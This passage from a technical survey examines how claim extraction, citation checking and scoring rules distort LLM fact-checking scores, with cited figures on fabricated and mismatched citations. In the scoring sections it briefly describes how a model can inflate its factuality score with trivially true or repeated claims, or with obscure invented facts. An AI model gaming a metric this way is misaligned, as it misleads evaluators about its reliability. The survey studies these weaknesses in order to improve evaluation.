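Most published error rates don't show how often attributions are lost, because they combine lost attributions with invented details and other faults. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, for instance, three annotators gave each extracted claim a single judgement on whether it preserved the meaning of the original sentence, including any attribution. All three agreed 74% of the time, the lowest rate for any of the five qualities they assessed.

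The Einstein sentence was the only case of this kind that Metropolitansky and Larson reported when they checked GPT-4o's breakdown of 80 sentences. This doesn't give an error rate, since they didn't count how many of the 80 contained an attribution. GPT-4o was also preparing the reference list for the evaluation, which is a different task from extracting claims.

Tran and colleagues search the original sentence for 27 reporting verbs, including "said", "claimed", "denied" and "confirmed", to check whether the extractor has kept them. The method takes little compute and is easy to audit, but it matches only the exact forms on the list, so it could recognise "warned" and miss "warns". It would also match "added" in "The city added a lane", where the verb doesn't report speech. Even when the extractor keeps the verb, the claim may name the wrong speaker.

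Training can also give an extractor little reason to keep attributions. The training method in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* scores each claim against a quality checklist, in which a single item worth 0.15 out of 1 covers attribution, times, places and conditions. If the extractor turns "Ruiz said the bridge opened in 1930" into "The bridge opened in 1930", the claim still scores 0.85 if it passes every other test. An opinion without its speaker would probably score zero, because the checklist rejects anything that isn't verifiable. The penalty is therefore smaller for factual statements, where readers are also less likely to notice the missing speaker.

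The model trained this way doesn't always identify attributions correctly. It detected one in a sentence that calls the musician known as Scientist a protégé of King Tubby, although the sentence doesn't report anyone's words.

Zhang and Liu's dataset could provide a more direct test. It identifies the speaker for more than 8,000 quotations, so a researcher could run an extractor on the surrounding paragraphs and count how many claims taken from quotations still name the right person. The results would apply to direct quotations in news writing. For chatbot answers, the test should also include paraphrases and cases like the Harwick report, where the source quotes someone and disagrees with them.

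## Citations and references

The Harwick answer puts "[1]" after its quotation from Ruiz. Suppose it also ended with a reference list in which entry 1 was "Harwick City Council (2025), *Condition of the Harwick Bridge*". The answer would then make three more claims, and a fact-checker would need different evidence for each.

| What the citation asserts | Evidence needed | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
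| The work exists | A catalogue, database or working web address | Nobody published such a report |
| Its author, title and date are as given | The catalogue entry or the title page | The council published it in 2023 |
| It supports the sentence | The text of the work | The report never quotes Ruiz |

All three can be correct when the sentence is false, because the source may be wrong. A true sentence can also have a bad citation. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, describes an AI agent that put the efficacy of a COVID-19 vaccine at about 91%. The agent cited an article by its PMID, its ID number in the biomedical research database PubMed, but that number belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right and the agent had named the correct trial, so a fact-checker that looked only at the sentence would probably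 have found nothing wrong.

Mismatches like this were far more common than invented references in Jeong's audit. The agents could search biomedical databases, and only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations failed to lead to a real paper. Of the citations that led to a real paper, 15.9% did not support the claim, as judged by a language model. The figure was 10.6% when a model from a different family judged them. Medical experts have not yet checked either estimate.

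### Reference entries counted as claims

An extractor that treats a reference list as ordinary text could turn the entry above into three statements: the council wrote the report, the report has this title, and it appeared in 2025. These are checkable, but they are about the report, not the bridge, so counting them with the other claims distorts the grounding score.

For example, if an answer makes eight claims about the bridge and the sources support six, its score is 75%. Five reference entries with three statements each would add 15 claims. A verifier with access to a library catalogue might confirm all 15, raising the score to 91% (21 of 23), while one that could see only the text of the sources might confirm none, lowering it to 26% (6 of 23).

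It is hard to say how often this happens. Metropolitansky and Larson left reference entries out of their sentence-level results. Xu and colleagues found very few claims about sources in Google's summaries, but those summaries have embedded links where an essay would have a reference list.

Xu and colleagues' extraction prompt excludes citations and source names "unless they are themselves part of a factual claim". Another rule keeps an attribution that is part of the meaning. The extractor should therefore keep the source in "Reuters reported that the bridge had closed" but remove it from "The bridge has closed (Reuters)", although both give Reuters as the source.

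### Citations removed before checking

Removing "[1]" from a claim is sensible because the marker is useless in a search query, but losing the record of which source the writer cited is harmful. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small model that judges whether a biomedical article supports a statement. For one test set, the researchers removed the bracketed markers but stored each statement with the PMID of the article it cited, so the model could still test the citation.

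Without that record, an invented reference becomes a missed claim, because the verifier never receives the answer's claim that the cited work exists. If the sentence containing the reference is true, a web search will probably find other support for it, so an answer could get full marks even if all its references were invented.

A fact-checker can also miss mismatched citations by pooling the sources. Xu and colleagues gave their verifier all the pages that a summary cited, which was reasonable because they were testing whether the summaries reflected their sources as a whole. But a claim linked to the wrong page could pass if another cited page supported it.

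*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) finds a similar gap in benchmarks for deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. The benchmarks test whether a cited page supports a claim, but not whether the web address exists. An invented address would presumably fail the support test too, since there is no page to read. But the developer could not tell whether the address was invented or the page was real but irrelevant, and these two faults need different fixes.

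### GPT-4o and GPT-5 in seven citation formats

Jin and colleagues used their model to study how the requested citation format affects errors. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions in each of seven formats. Five were written styles (NLM, AMA, Vancouver, APA and MLA), which give details such as the author, title and date. One of the other two used only a PMID, and the other used only a DOI, a code that publishers assign to articles.

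GPT-5 then extracted every claim that had a citation, along with the full reference entry. Jin and colleagues instructed it to repeat a claim once for each citation if there were several. A program looked up each reference in PubMed, and Med-V1 compared the claim with the title and abstract of the matching article. The researchers called a citation fabricated if the program found no match, and a claim unsupported if the matching article did not even partly support it.

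The last two columns below cover only citations that had a match. Jin and colleagues give one range per model for unsupported claims across all five written styles, so the first two rows have the same figures.

| Format | Fabricated | Unsupported, GPT-4o | Unsupported, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLM, AMA, Vancouver | 16.7–38.6% | 42.8–55.8% | 44.9–53.0% |
| APA, MLA | 49.6–55.4% | 42.8–55.8% | 44.9–53.0% |
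| PMID only | 0% | 96.3% | 85.7% |
| DOI only | Most | Above 80% | 47.5% |

The PMID format had the highest rate of unsupported claims for both models, yet a test that checked only whether the cited article exists would rate it as perfect. PubMed numbers its articles in sequence, so almost any plausible number belongs to some article. An invented author and title are much less likely to match a real article.

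Even if one written style had combined the best match rate with the best support rate, fewer than half of its citations would have passed both tests. GPT-5 made 18.6 to 36.3 cited claims per answer, compared with 5.1 to 7.4 for GPT-4o, though some of the difference could come from repeating claims with several citations. Only 2.6 to 8.3 of GPT-5's claims per answer had support. Answers by human experts averaged 10.3 cited claims.

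The fabrication rates are probably too high, because a real book or government web page that is not in PubMed counts as fabricated. The program also accepted the top-ranked match for references in the written styles. If it matched an invented reference to a real article, the error would have counted as unsupported instead of fabricated.

The rates of unsupported claims for the written styles should also be read with caution. Jin and colleagues ran Med-V1 on about 57,000 cited statements from published clinical guidelines, and it rated 54.2% as at least partly supported. Under the definition they applied to the language models, the other 45.8% would count as hallucinations, about the same as GPT-5's rate. Guideline authors seem unlikely to get nearly half their citations wrong. Many of these statements probably depend on details in the full article that the abstract leaves out. When two annotators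 reviewed 100 guideline citations that Med-V1 had marked as contradicting the source, they confirmed only 32 as errors. The rates for PMIDs are too high to be explained mainly by details missing from the abstract.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 apparently wrote their references from memory, which would explain why they invented so many more than Jeong's agents did. Access to a database seems to prevent most invented references, but many mismatched ones remain.

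### Why a citation does not identify a claim

A claim detector could save effort by treating every sentence with a citation as a claim and skipping the rest. Jin and colleagues' extraction prompt partly does this by returning only claims with citations. That suits a study of citations, but a fact-checker that worked this way would miss every error in an uncited claim.

Some cited sentences contain nothing to check. "Engineers should inspect old cables every year [2]" is advice, and "See [3] for a fuller account" only directs the reader elsewhere. Jin and colleagues found that some cited sentences in clinical guidelines were unsuitable for checking, such as those that cited an experimental method, so they used GPT-4o-mini to filter the sentences.

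Many uncited sentences make claims. In the Harwick answer, the statement that the city stopped inspections has no citation, and it is the one the report contradicts. Writers also often put a single citation at the end of a paragraph to cover several sentences. When *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tested research agents on revising their reports, an average of 21% of the revised reports in one setting cited no web address. It therefore makes sense that Metropolitansky and Larson told annotators to ignore citation markers.

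### Citation precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a text cites its sources. They judge the writer's citations, unlike the precision and recall of a claim detector. In their simplest form, they are

citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations checked

citation recall = sentences supported by their citations ÷ sentences that need a citation

where the top of the recall formula counts only sentences that need a citation. Uncited sentences do not affect precision. A report with one correct citation and 99 uncited facts would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 1%.

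Both measures depend on which sentences the evaluator thinks need a citation. For example, a report might have 20 sentences, 16 of them with one citation each. Twelve of the citations support their sentences and four do not. One evaluator requires a citation for every sentence. Another exempts five sentences as summaries or advice and ignores any citations in them. Of those five, three have a citation that doesn't support the sentence and two have no citation.

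| Sentences that need a citation | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 12/16 = 75% | 12/20 = 60% |
| 15 of the 20 | 12/13 = 92% | 12/15 = 80% |

The report is identical in both rows. The evaluator could count all 16 citations so that the exemptions don't affect precision, but a citation attached to advice would then count as wrong because it has no claim to support.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) includes the rules used to audit research agents. The prompt exempts introductions to points that the text later covers in full, transitions, summaries of earlier information, and "reasoning or inference derived from previous information". Exempting inferences is risky. If a report describes two sound cables and concludes that the whole bridge is safe, that conclusion may be its most important and least justified claim.

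A second prompt in the same audit identifies which citations belong to a sentence. Its category for sentences that need no citation includes widely accepted facts and subjective claims but excludes the report's conclusions and findings. The prompts serve different purposes, so they do not strictly conflict, but an evaluator who used the second to choose the sentences would probably get a different recall. Neither list matches the set of checkable claims, since a widely accepted fact is checkable without a citation.

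### Separating uncited claims from wrongly cited ones

A sentence can lower citation recall because it has no citation, because its citation is inadequate, or because the writer made something up. Hirsch and colleagues count these cases separately. They audited three open-source systems in which several agents pass information to one another before a main agent assembles the report. A language model compared each sampled sentence with the information the agent had received and sorted the errors into four types:

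- **Hallucination:** the information does not fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the sentence depends on information that arrived without a citation.
- **Uncited output:** the information had a citation, but the agent dropped it.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent cited some of the necessary sources but not all.

In one case of insufficient citations, an agent wrote that the accounting firm PwC was investing $1 billion in AI, or about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The press release it cited confirmed the investment, but the percentage came from other documents.

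The model tests for hallucination first, so it labels an invented sentence with no citation only as a hallucination, not as "uncited output". The automated labels matched the human ones for 76% of the 50 sentences checked.

The results show that recall is a poor guide to the cause of errors. The last column below is a rough estimate, equal to the share of sentences that failed the recall test multiplied by the share of traced errors that were hallucinations. This estimate depends on the traced errors being typical of the rest.

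| System | Citation recall | Hallucinations among traced errors | Estimated share of sentences hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | 88% |

MS-Agent has less than half of AI-Q's recall but may invent less. Hirsch and colleagues discard its citations to internal notes that readers cannot see. TrajectoryKit often attaches invented statistics to real sources.

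Hirsch and colleagues also told AI-Q's main agent not to use information without citations. Across 50 research tasks, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% and precision from 87.6% to 91.0%. The standard errors on recall were three to four points, so chance may explain some of the gain in recall. Dropped citations fell from 48% to 13% of the main agent's errors, while the other two kinds of citation error together rose from about 22% to about 47%.

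*Beyond Single-shot Writing* uses a simpler breakdown, counting how many claims an agent's report makes, how many have a citation and how many have support. After revisions, reports by OpenAI's agent had on average 7.0 fewer supported claims and 11.2 fewer citations. Another agent, LC ODR, added claims in one setting without a proportionate increase in supported ones. Both changes reduce citation quality, but OpenAI's agent needs to keep its existing sources, while LC ODR needs to find evidence for the claims it adds.

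## Implied claims and claims lost in extraction

Readers can take several beliefs from a sentence that states only one directly. The Harwick answer includes the sentence "After the city stopped inspections in 2019, repairs were delayed." Its main clause covers only the delay, so a fact-checker that reads only main clauses would miss the false claim about inspections.

### Presupposition, implicature and context

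A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. It usually survives when someone denies the sentence or turns it into a question. The question "Were repairs delayed after the city stopped inspections in 2019?" still presupposes that the city stopped inspections. The word "stopped" also presupposes that the city had been doing inspections before then.

An implicature is something a sentence suggests without stating it or taking it for granted. "Two of the cables passed inspection" suggests that the others failed, but the writer could add "and so did the rest" without contradiction. The Harwick sentence suggests that the end of inspections delayed repairs. This is also an implicature, because the writer could add "for unrelated reasons".

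Some claims are incomplete without context. A model's answer of "Yes" to the question "Is the bridge safe?" is a claim that the bridge is safe. Claimify's prompt includes a similar case, in which the one-word sentence "John" contains a verifiable claim because it follows a question about who runs a company. A detector that processes each sentence separately would probably skip both answers.

The user's question can also contain a mistake. Suppose the user asks why the city stopped inspections, when it didn't stop them, and the model replies "To save money." The full claim is that the city stopped inspections to save money. The false part came from the user, but the answer implies it too, so the fact-checker should count the error against the answer.

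Claimify does extract some presuppositions. Its prompt reduces "Smith's advocacy for renewable energy is crucial in addressing these challenges" to "Smith advocates for renewable energy". The main assertion is an opinion, so only the presupposition is checkable. The Harwick sentence is harder in one respect, because its main clause is already a checkable fact and an extractor could stop there.

### Relations lost by splitting

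Splitting a sentence can also remove a claim that the sentence makes openly. Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *CLATTER*, a method for guiding models through fact-checking step by step, assume that a sentence is equivalent to the smaller facts it contains. This works for "The bridge opened in 1931 and carries 40,000 vehicles a day", but not for every sentence:

| Sentence | Claims after a careless split | Error |
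|---|---|---|
| "Repairs were late because inspections stopped." | Repairs were late. Inspections stopped. | Loses the claim about the cause |
| "Only the east cable needs replacing." | The east cable needs replacing. | Loses the claim that the other cables don't |
| "If the cables fail, the city will close the bridge." | The cables will fail. The city will close the bridge. | Adds two claims that the sentence doesn't make |

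"A because B" implies both A and B, but both can be true without B having caused A. If inspections had stopped but a steel shortage had delayed repairs, a verifier would mark both claims in the first row as supported and never test the false explanation. The extractor can avoid this by adding a third claim, "The end of inspections delayed repairs."

Repeating the shared part of a sentence in each extracted claim can also preserve a relation. Eliav and colleagues give the example of a sentence that describes two circumstances in which charity can be wrong. Both extracted claims keep the words "Charity can be wrong when", so neither becomes a general statement about charity.

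Metropolitansky and Larson show how real extractors lose the connections between ideas. One list of claims about gene therapy included its aim of treating genetic diseases and its delivery of corrected genes, but no claim connected the two. Another list included the claims that music can release brain chemicals and that dopamine is a brain chemical, but omitted the original claim that music can release dopamine.

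GPT-4o, which rated how much of the original each list covered, counted the missing relation as covered in both. Metropolitansky and Larson disputed 25 of its coverage labels, and 24 of those overstated coverage. Their coverage scores may therefore slightly understate how often extractors lose relations.

In Eliav and colleagues' study, two of the authors checked whether models' splits covered everything in the original text. Between 90% and 95% did, depending on the model and prompt. Each figure comes from only 40 examples, and the results don't separate lost relations from other omissions.

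### True statements that mislead

An answer can mislead without making a false claim. "The bridge passed its 2018 inspection" may be accurate, but a reader would draw the wrong conclusion if the bridge had failed a later one. Similarly, the Harwick answer quotes Ruiz correctly but leaves out the report's disagreement with her.

Better claim extraction can't catch an important omission, because the missing fact isn't in the answer. A fact-checker would have to start from the source, list its main findings, and check whether the answer omits one that would change a reader's conclusion. Every summary leaves out most of its source, so someone has to judge which omissions matter. Because this takes judgment, it makes sense to report serious omissions separately from the grounding score.

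### Claims that systems discard on purpose

SAFE's relevance check can discard checkable claims. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer about two types of knowledge. SAFE removed the claim that "a priori" knowledge is independent of experience, although that claim defines one of the two types.

Claimify also loses clear claims when it drops an ambiguous sentence, such as the list item "The announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018". Taniguchi may have made the announcement or created the project. Under either reading, someone announced the winning project on that date, so a less strict system could have checked the date.

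Claimify discarded at most 5.4% of sentences as ambiguous with each model tested, or about two in a forty-sentence answer. Its published recall doesn't count the claims lost this way. Other systems that use Claimify can lose these claims too. For example, *VeriTrail* (2025), a method for tracing unsupported claims through several stages of text generation, uses Claimify to extract claims in its experiments.

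The ambiguity rule can also favour vague writing. Claimify may reject a sentence containing "next year" if the context doesn't show which year the writer means. But it may accept "The unemployment rate decreased in California", which gives no date, because no phrase in it has two meanings.

#### List items without their introduction

The introduction to a list can reverse the meaning of an item. If a list begins with "The report rejects these statements", the item "The bridge is unsafe" means nearly the opposite of what it means alone.

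How far into a list an extractor still has access to the introduction depends on how much earlier text it receives. The table is based on the settings from Metropolitansky and Larson's study and the assumption that each item is one sentence on its own line.

| System | Earlier text available | First item read without the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| DnD | None outside the item's own line | First |
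| AFaCTA | One sentence | Second |
| VeriScore | Three sentences | Fourth |
| Claimify | Five sentences | Sixth |

SAFE splits each item without context, then uses the whole answer to revise the resulting claims. This revision can restore a missing name but not a claim that SAFE failed to extract.

A model may not use the introduction to a list when extracting claims, even if the introduction is in its input. GPT-4o turned an item under "Some of the ways to improve public health literacy" into four fragments, such as "Creating information that is understandable by people based on their existing skills". None included the goal of improving public health literacy.

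#### A limit of ten claims

The method in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* extracts at most ten claims from an answer, however long it is. This limits the number of comparisons the verifier makes, which can reach 31 source passages per claim. The limit may exclude few claims from short summaries, which make up much of the paper's test data, but the paper doesn't measure how many are lost.

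Longer answers can easily exceed the ten-claim limit. In a benchmark by Wan and colleagues, answers averaged 31 sentences and about 18 claims after human correction. Ten claims would be little more than half of those in an average answer. The extraction prompt doesn't tell the model which claims to choose, so a model that works through the text in order would leave the end unchecked.

The limit matters more because the method flags the whole answer if the source contradicts even one claim more strongly than it supports that claim. If the only false claim came eleventh, the answer could go unflagged.

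The model also has instructions not to "fix, rephrase, or interpret" claims, which leaves little room to extract implied ones. Yet one reason the paper gives for using a language model to extract claims is that it can find implicit statements.

### Extracting from longer passages

Wan and colleagues designed FaStfact partly to recover claims that span several sentences. In one of their examples, an answer describes automated screening of online products under one heading and human review under another. SAFE missed the claim that the moderation process has these two steps because it split each sentence separately. FaStfact gives the extractor a chunk of the answer that can range from one sentence to the full text.

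To estimate how many claims VeriScore misses, Wan and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find additional claims in a sample of answers. The missing claims equalled 9.5% of the extracted ones for answers by DeepSeek-R1 and 18.7% for those by GPT-4o, with two other models in between. Gemini classified most of the losses as the result of a relevance check, but Wan and colleagues' description of VeriScore includes no such step. The totals are therefore more informative than the explanation, although they also depend on one model's output.

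FaStfact also misses claims. Ten annotators corrected its output for 400 answers and added an average of 2.2 claims per answer, or about 12% of the final lists. The share was about 8% for questions that required expert knowledge and 16% for the longest answers, which averaged 52 sentences. These figures may be too low, because annotators who start from an existing list can overlook the same claims that the extractor missed.

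Wan and colleagues also compared the number of claims each system extracted with the number in the corrected lists. FaStfact was off by an average of 3.4 claims per answer, compared with 7.3 for VeriScore and 14.3 for SAFE. The comparison favours FaStfact because the lists began as its own output. Wan and colleagues also varied the chunk size and got the closest counts with chunks of 28 sentences or more.

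This is good evidence that sentence-by-sentence extraction produces the wrong number of claims, but weaker evidence that longer chunks recover missing ones. Longer chunks also reduce repeated claims, which brings the count closer to the human one without adding new claims. A direct test would count how many implied and multi-sentence claims each chunk size recovers.

### Questions, brackets and whole sentences

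In *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022), Jifan Chen and colleagues proposed another approach, which is to turn possible implications into questions. For the Harwick sentence, the literal questions could be whether repairs were late and whether inspections stopped, and an implied question could be whether one caused the other.

Questions make it easier to investigate an implication without first deciding that the writer asserted it. But a model can always generate another question, such as whether the lack of inspections weakened the cables. If the evidence shows that it didn't, the fact-checker could penalise the answer for an idea that came from the question generator.

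Claimify's square brackets make this risk easier to see, but they don't mark changes to the rest of a claim. In one example in Claimify's prompt, "Other agencies decreased their deficit" becomes a bracketed claim that they "increased" it, a reversal that an auditor who checked only the brackets would miss.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the splitting. It removes sentences with nothing to check, then uses a model to identify which people, places and other things each remaining sentence connects. If these form a single compact network, the verifier judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, it checks the connections one at a time, with the full sentence as context, including causal words, hedges and attributions.

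In tests with five language models, ElementCheck had the best average score among the systems compared, on a measure that also accounts for coverage. One of its three test sets came from Wan and colleagues' benchmark. To build it, Wang and colleagues matched human-checked claims to individual sentences and kept a match only if the sentence explicitly supported the claim. The test set therefore probably contains few claims that readers have to infer from more than one sentence.

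Checking the whole sentence would preserve the word "because", but a single verdict gives the user less detail. If the verifier marks the Harwick sentence as contradicted, the user can't tell whether the error concerns the repairs, the inspections or both. Extracting the separate facts and keeping the original sentence would solve this but would require an extra check.

### When an implication counts as a claim

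Extractors can add meaning that isn't in the text. One answer in Metropolitansky and Larson's study stated that the Eiffel Tower was the centrepiece of the 1889 World's Fair and that some critics disliked it. An extractor produced a claim about critics "present at" the fair, though the answer hadn't said they were there. In another answer, "these technologies" referred to digital health tools, but the extractor also applied the phrase to brain mapping and smart pills, which the answer had listed separately.

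Metropolitansky and Larson use two standards that could help set a limit. The first, entailment, requires that an extracted claim be true if the original text is true. The second, used to resolve ambiguity, is whether a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning.

Testing for entailment works well for presuppositions and for claims completed by context, provided the test includes that context. An older entailment model's labels differed from Metropolitansky and Larson's on 32 of 80 claims when its input was only the source sentence, and on 12 when the input also included the question and surrounding text. With only the sentence, for example, it rejected a claim about the programming language Plankalkül because the sentence used "it" instead of the language's name.

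But entailment excludes every implicature, including misleading ones that almost all readers would accept. Reader agreement can include these, although readers may also agree on a conclusion that the writer never intended. A reasonable test therefore combines the two. The fact-checker should count an implication as a claim if denying it would contradict the text, or if the text would fail to answer the user's question or make little sense without it.

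| Possible claim from the Harwick sentence | Would denying it contradict the sentence? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The city stopped inspections in 2019. | Yes | Count it |
| The city inspected the bridge before 2019. | Yes | Count it |
| The end of inspections delayed repairs. | No | Count it if the user asked why repairs were late |
| The lack of inspections weakened the cables. | No | Leave it out |

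The sentence in the third row may give only a sequence of events if the user asked for a general summary, but a user who asked "Why were repairs late?" would reasonably read it as an explanation. The extractor therefore needs the user's question as well as the answer. It should also label the causal claim as inferred, so an auditor can disagree with that reading without rechecking the evidence.

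## How boundary errors change a grounding score

An extractor can add, drop or alter a claim, and each mistake changes the fraction used as the grounding score. Simple algebra gives the size and direction of the change.

### The formula

Suppose an answer makes N real claims and the evidence supports S of them, so the correct score is S/N. The extractor finds a share *a* of the supported claims and a share *b* of the unsupported ones. It also produces F spurious claims, and the verifier marks a share *q* of those as supported. The fact-checker then reports

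measured score = (aS + qF) ÷ (aS + b(N − S) + F).

The grounding score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of extracted claims. The formula assumes that the verifier is right about every real claim. It also covers altered claims if each one counts as a missed claim plus a spurious one. For example, an extractor that drops "may" from the sentence about corrosion misses the original claim and adds a spurious one.

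The table applies the formula to an answer with 100 real claims, 80 of them supported.

| Extraction errors | Calculation | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80/100 | 80% |
| 20 spurious claims, 4 of them supported | 84/120 | 70% |
| 20 spurious claims, all supported | 100/120 | 83% |
| Misses 10% of supported and 50% of unsupported claims | 72/82 | 88% |

Spurious claims pull the score towards *q*, which is usually low for greetings and update dates and high for trivial truths. *Core* (2024) explains that a model can inflate its score by stating vague facts that are trivially true or by repeating the facts it is most likely to have right. Repeated claims aren't spurious, but they affect the score in the same way. To counter both, *Core* checks only claims that are informative and unique.

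Metropolitansky and Larson's detection rates allow a rough estimate of how large this effect could be. The estimate assumes that each flagged sentence yields one claim, that 80% of the real claims are supported, and that each system misses supported and unsupported claims at the same rate. DnD would score 58% if the evidence supported a fifth of its spurious claims and 87% if it supported all of them. Claimify would score 76% and 81% in the same two cases.

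*Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, argues that missed claims merely reduce coverage, whereas badly formed claims confuse the verifier. Missed claims do merely reduce coverage if the extractor misses supported and unsupported claims equally often. When *a* = *b* and there are no spurious claims, the score is still S/N on average, even if half the claims are missing.

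If an extractor misses supported and unsupported claims at different rates, the score can be badly wrong. Fenice, one of the extractors that *Peerify* tested, found 53.8% of the reference claims. On an answer with a correct score of 80%, an extractor with that recall could produce a score of 63% if it missed only supported claims, or 100% if it missed all the unsupported ones. A single recall figure can't narrow this range because it doesn't show how many of the missed claims were supported.

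One reason to expect *b* to be lower than *a* is that some extractors discard hedged sentences, which may contain more errors than other sentences. Song and colleagues also found that long, complex claims often received inconclusive verdicts, so an extractor that skipped sentences containing such claims would probably raise the score.

### When the errors cancel

If p is the correct score, S/N, and C is the number of extracted claims, the formula rearranges to

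measured score − p = [N × p(1 − p)(a − b) + F(q − p)] ÷ C.

The first term is the effect of uneven misses, and the second is the effect of spurious claims. The score is correct if both terms are zero or if they cancel.

For example, the extractor in the last row of the table finds 72 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones. If it also adds eight spurious claims with no support, the score is 72/90, or 80%, which matches the human score exactly. But the list of 18 unsupported claims contains eight false alarms and only half of the real errors, so an auditor who used it to correct the answer would do poorly.

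The cancellation also depends on p. If a second model had 60 supported claims out of 100, the same extractor with the same error rates would give it 54/82, or 66%. The 20-point gap between the models would shrink to 14 points. A fact-checker's score may therefore match the human score for one model but be wrong for another.

### Three scores for the Harwick answer

The Harwick answer gets very different scores under three extraction policies. The first turns the main point of every sentence into an unhedged assertion. The second keeps only plain statements in main clauses. The third keeps hedges, attributions and presuppositions but leaves out the update date and the remark about the search.

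| Extracted claim | Flat assertions | Plain statements only | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| The bridge carries 40,000 vehicles a day. | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Repairs were delayed. | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| The report was updated on 3 May 2026. | Unsupported | – | – |
| Corrosion has weakened two cables. | Unsupported | – | – |
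| The bridge is safe for another decade. | Contradicted | – | – |
| The cost of repairs is unknown. | Unsupported | – | – |
| Corrosion may have weakened two cables. | – | – | Supported |
| Ruiz said the bridge "is safe for another decade". | – | – | Supported |
| The city stopped inspections in 2019. | – | – | Contradicted |
| **Score** | **3/7 = 43%** | **3/3 = 100%** | **5/6 = 83%** |

Only the third policy finds the real error, the claim about inspections. The first wrongly flags four claims as unsupported. A developer who rejected answers scoring below 80% would reject this one under the first policy because of claims it doesn't contain, and would accept it under the second with no sign of the error.

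If the third list is the standard, the first two policies both find the same three of the five supported claims and miss the one unsupported claim. The 57-point gap between their scores comes entirely from the four spurious claims.

The third score also depends on what the policy counts as a claim. The word "stopped" presupposes that there were earlier inspections, and listing that as a separate claim would make the score 6/7, or 86%. The policy also leaves the "[1]" to a separate citation check.

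### Claims without a verdict

The scoring rule can affect the score as much as the extractor does. In Song and colleagues' sample of 320 claims, the evidence supported 176 and contradicted 9. If the 135 inconclusive claims count against the model, its score is 176/320, or 55%. Excluding them raises the score to 176/185, or 95%.

The lower figure counts every inconclusive claim as an error. The higher figure is a fair estimate only if inconclusive claims are true as often as the others. That seems unlikely, because a search often finds nothing about an invented detail.

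Boundary errors also affect the two scores differently. Adding 20 spurious claims with no evidence either way would lower the first score, which counts inconclusive claims, to 52%. The second score, which excludes them, would stay at 95%. But excluding inconclusive claims also lets a model invent obscure facts without lowering its score. Reporting the shares of supported, contradicted and inconclusive claims would avoid having to choose between the two scores.

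Some inconclusive claims are too vague. One claim was that a systematic review on sex differences in the effects of nicotine had appeared in a certain journal in 2019, but it didn't identify the review. Showing the verifier the whole answer along with the claim might solve this, but *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) found a serious side effect. One model, LLM-jp-4, marked 93% of claims as supported when it saw the question and full response, up from 54%, even though it was instructed to judge only the target claim and use the rest to resolve references.

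### F1@K

Using VeriScore's F1@K, which combines precision with recall, changes which errors raise the score. The table repeats the four earlier cases with K, the number of supported claims needed for full recall, set to 100.

| Extraction errors | Plain score | F1@K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 20 spurious claims, 4 of them supported | 70% | 76% |
| 20 spurious claims, all supported | 83% | 91% |
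| Misses 10% of supported and 50% of unsupported claims | 88% | 79% |

Supported spurious claims raise the score much more under F1@K, because each one increases both precision and recall. Missed claims no longer raise the score in this example, because losing eight supported claims lowers recall.

That protection depends on K staying fixed, but K is the median number of extracted claims. In Song and colleagues' tests, it ranged from 11 for ordinary ChatGPT conversations to 32 for one set of factual questions. If an extractor misses half the claims in every answer, K halves too, and recall stays the same. The recall in F1@K measures how many claims a model produces compared with other models, so it can't show how many the extractor missed.

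F1@K also favours long answers, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. One version of GPT-3.5 wrote 8.6 sentences per answer and scored 43.5 on average, while another wrote 16 and scored 56.0. They attribute the first version's lower score to its shorter answers.

In their comparison of training methods, Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models used to set K could move F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. They also found that leaving out answers with no extracted claims, which receive a precision of zero, raised the precision of one method, FAITH, from 0.101 to 0.781 on a set of general instructions. If precision is an average over answers, only about 13% of FAITH's answers had any extracted claims. An answer with no extracted claims might be a refusal, a piece of advice, or a factual answer whose claims the extractor missed, but all of these receive the same zero.

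### When one claim fails the whole answer

Some benchmarks give no partial credit. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark of 1,719 requests about supplied documents. Language models judge the responses, and each judge passes a response only if every claim in it is grounded in the prompt or needs no grounding.

This rule magnifies small detection errors. Suppose a fully grounded response contains 20 pieces of text that make no checkable claim, and the judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each one. The response passes with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so a third of such responses fail. The same flags would lower an ordinary grounding score by an average of at most two points.

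Real errors are probably not independent. A judge that wrongly flags a particular disclaimer may fail every response that contains it, and few others. At the same average error rate, fewer responses would fail than if errors were independent, but most of the failures would come from models that use that disclaimer often.

Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts with each of three judges on about 400 human-labelled responses. The table shows results for three of the prompts. The first figure in each cell is the share of sound responses that the judge rejected, and the second is the share of unsound responses that it accepted.

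| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole response | 1% / 94% | 4% / 95% | 7% / 73% |
| A label for each sentence | 17% / 32% | 5% / 56% | 35% / 34% |
| A label for each sentence, then a second check | 39% / 18% | 21% / 37% | 49% / 26% |

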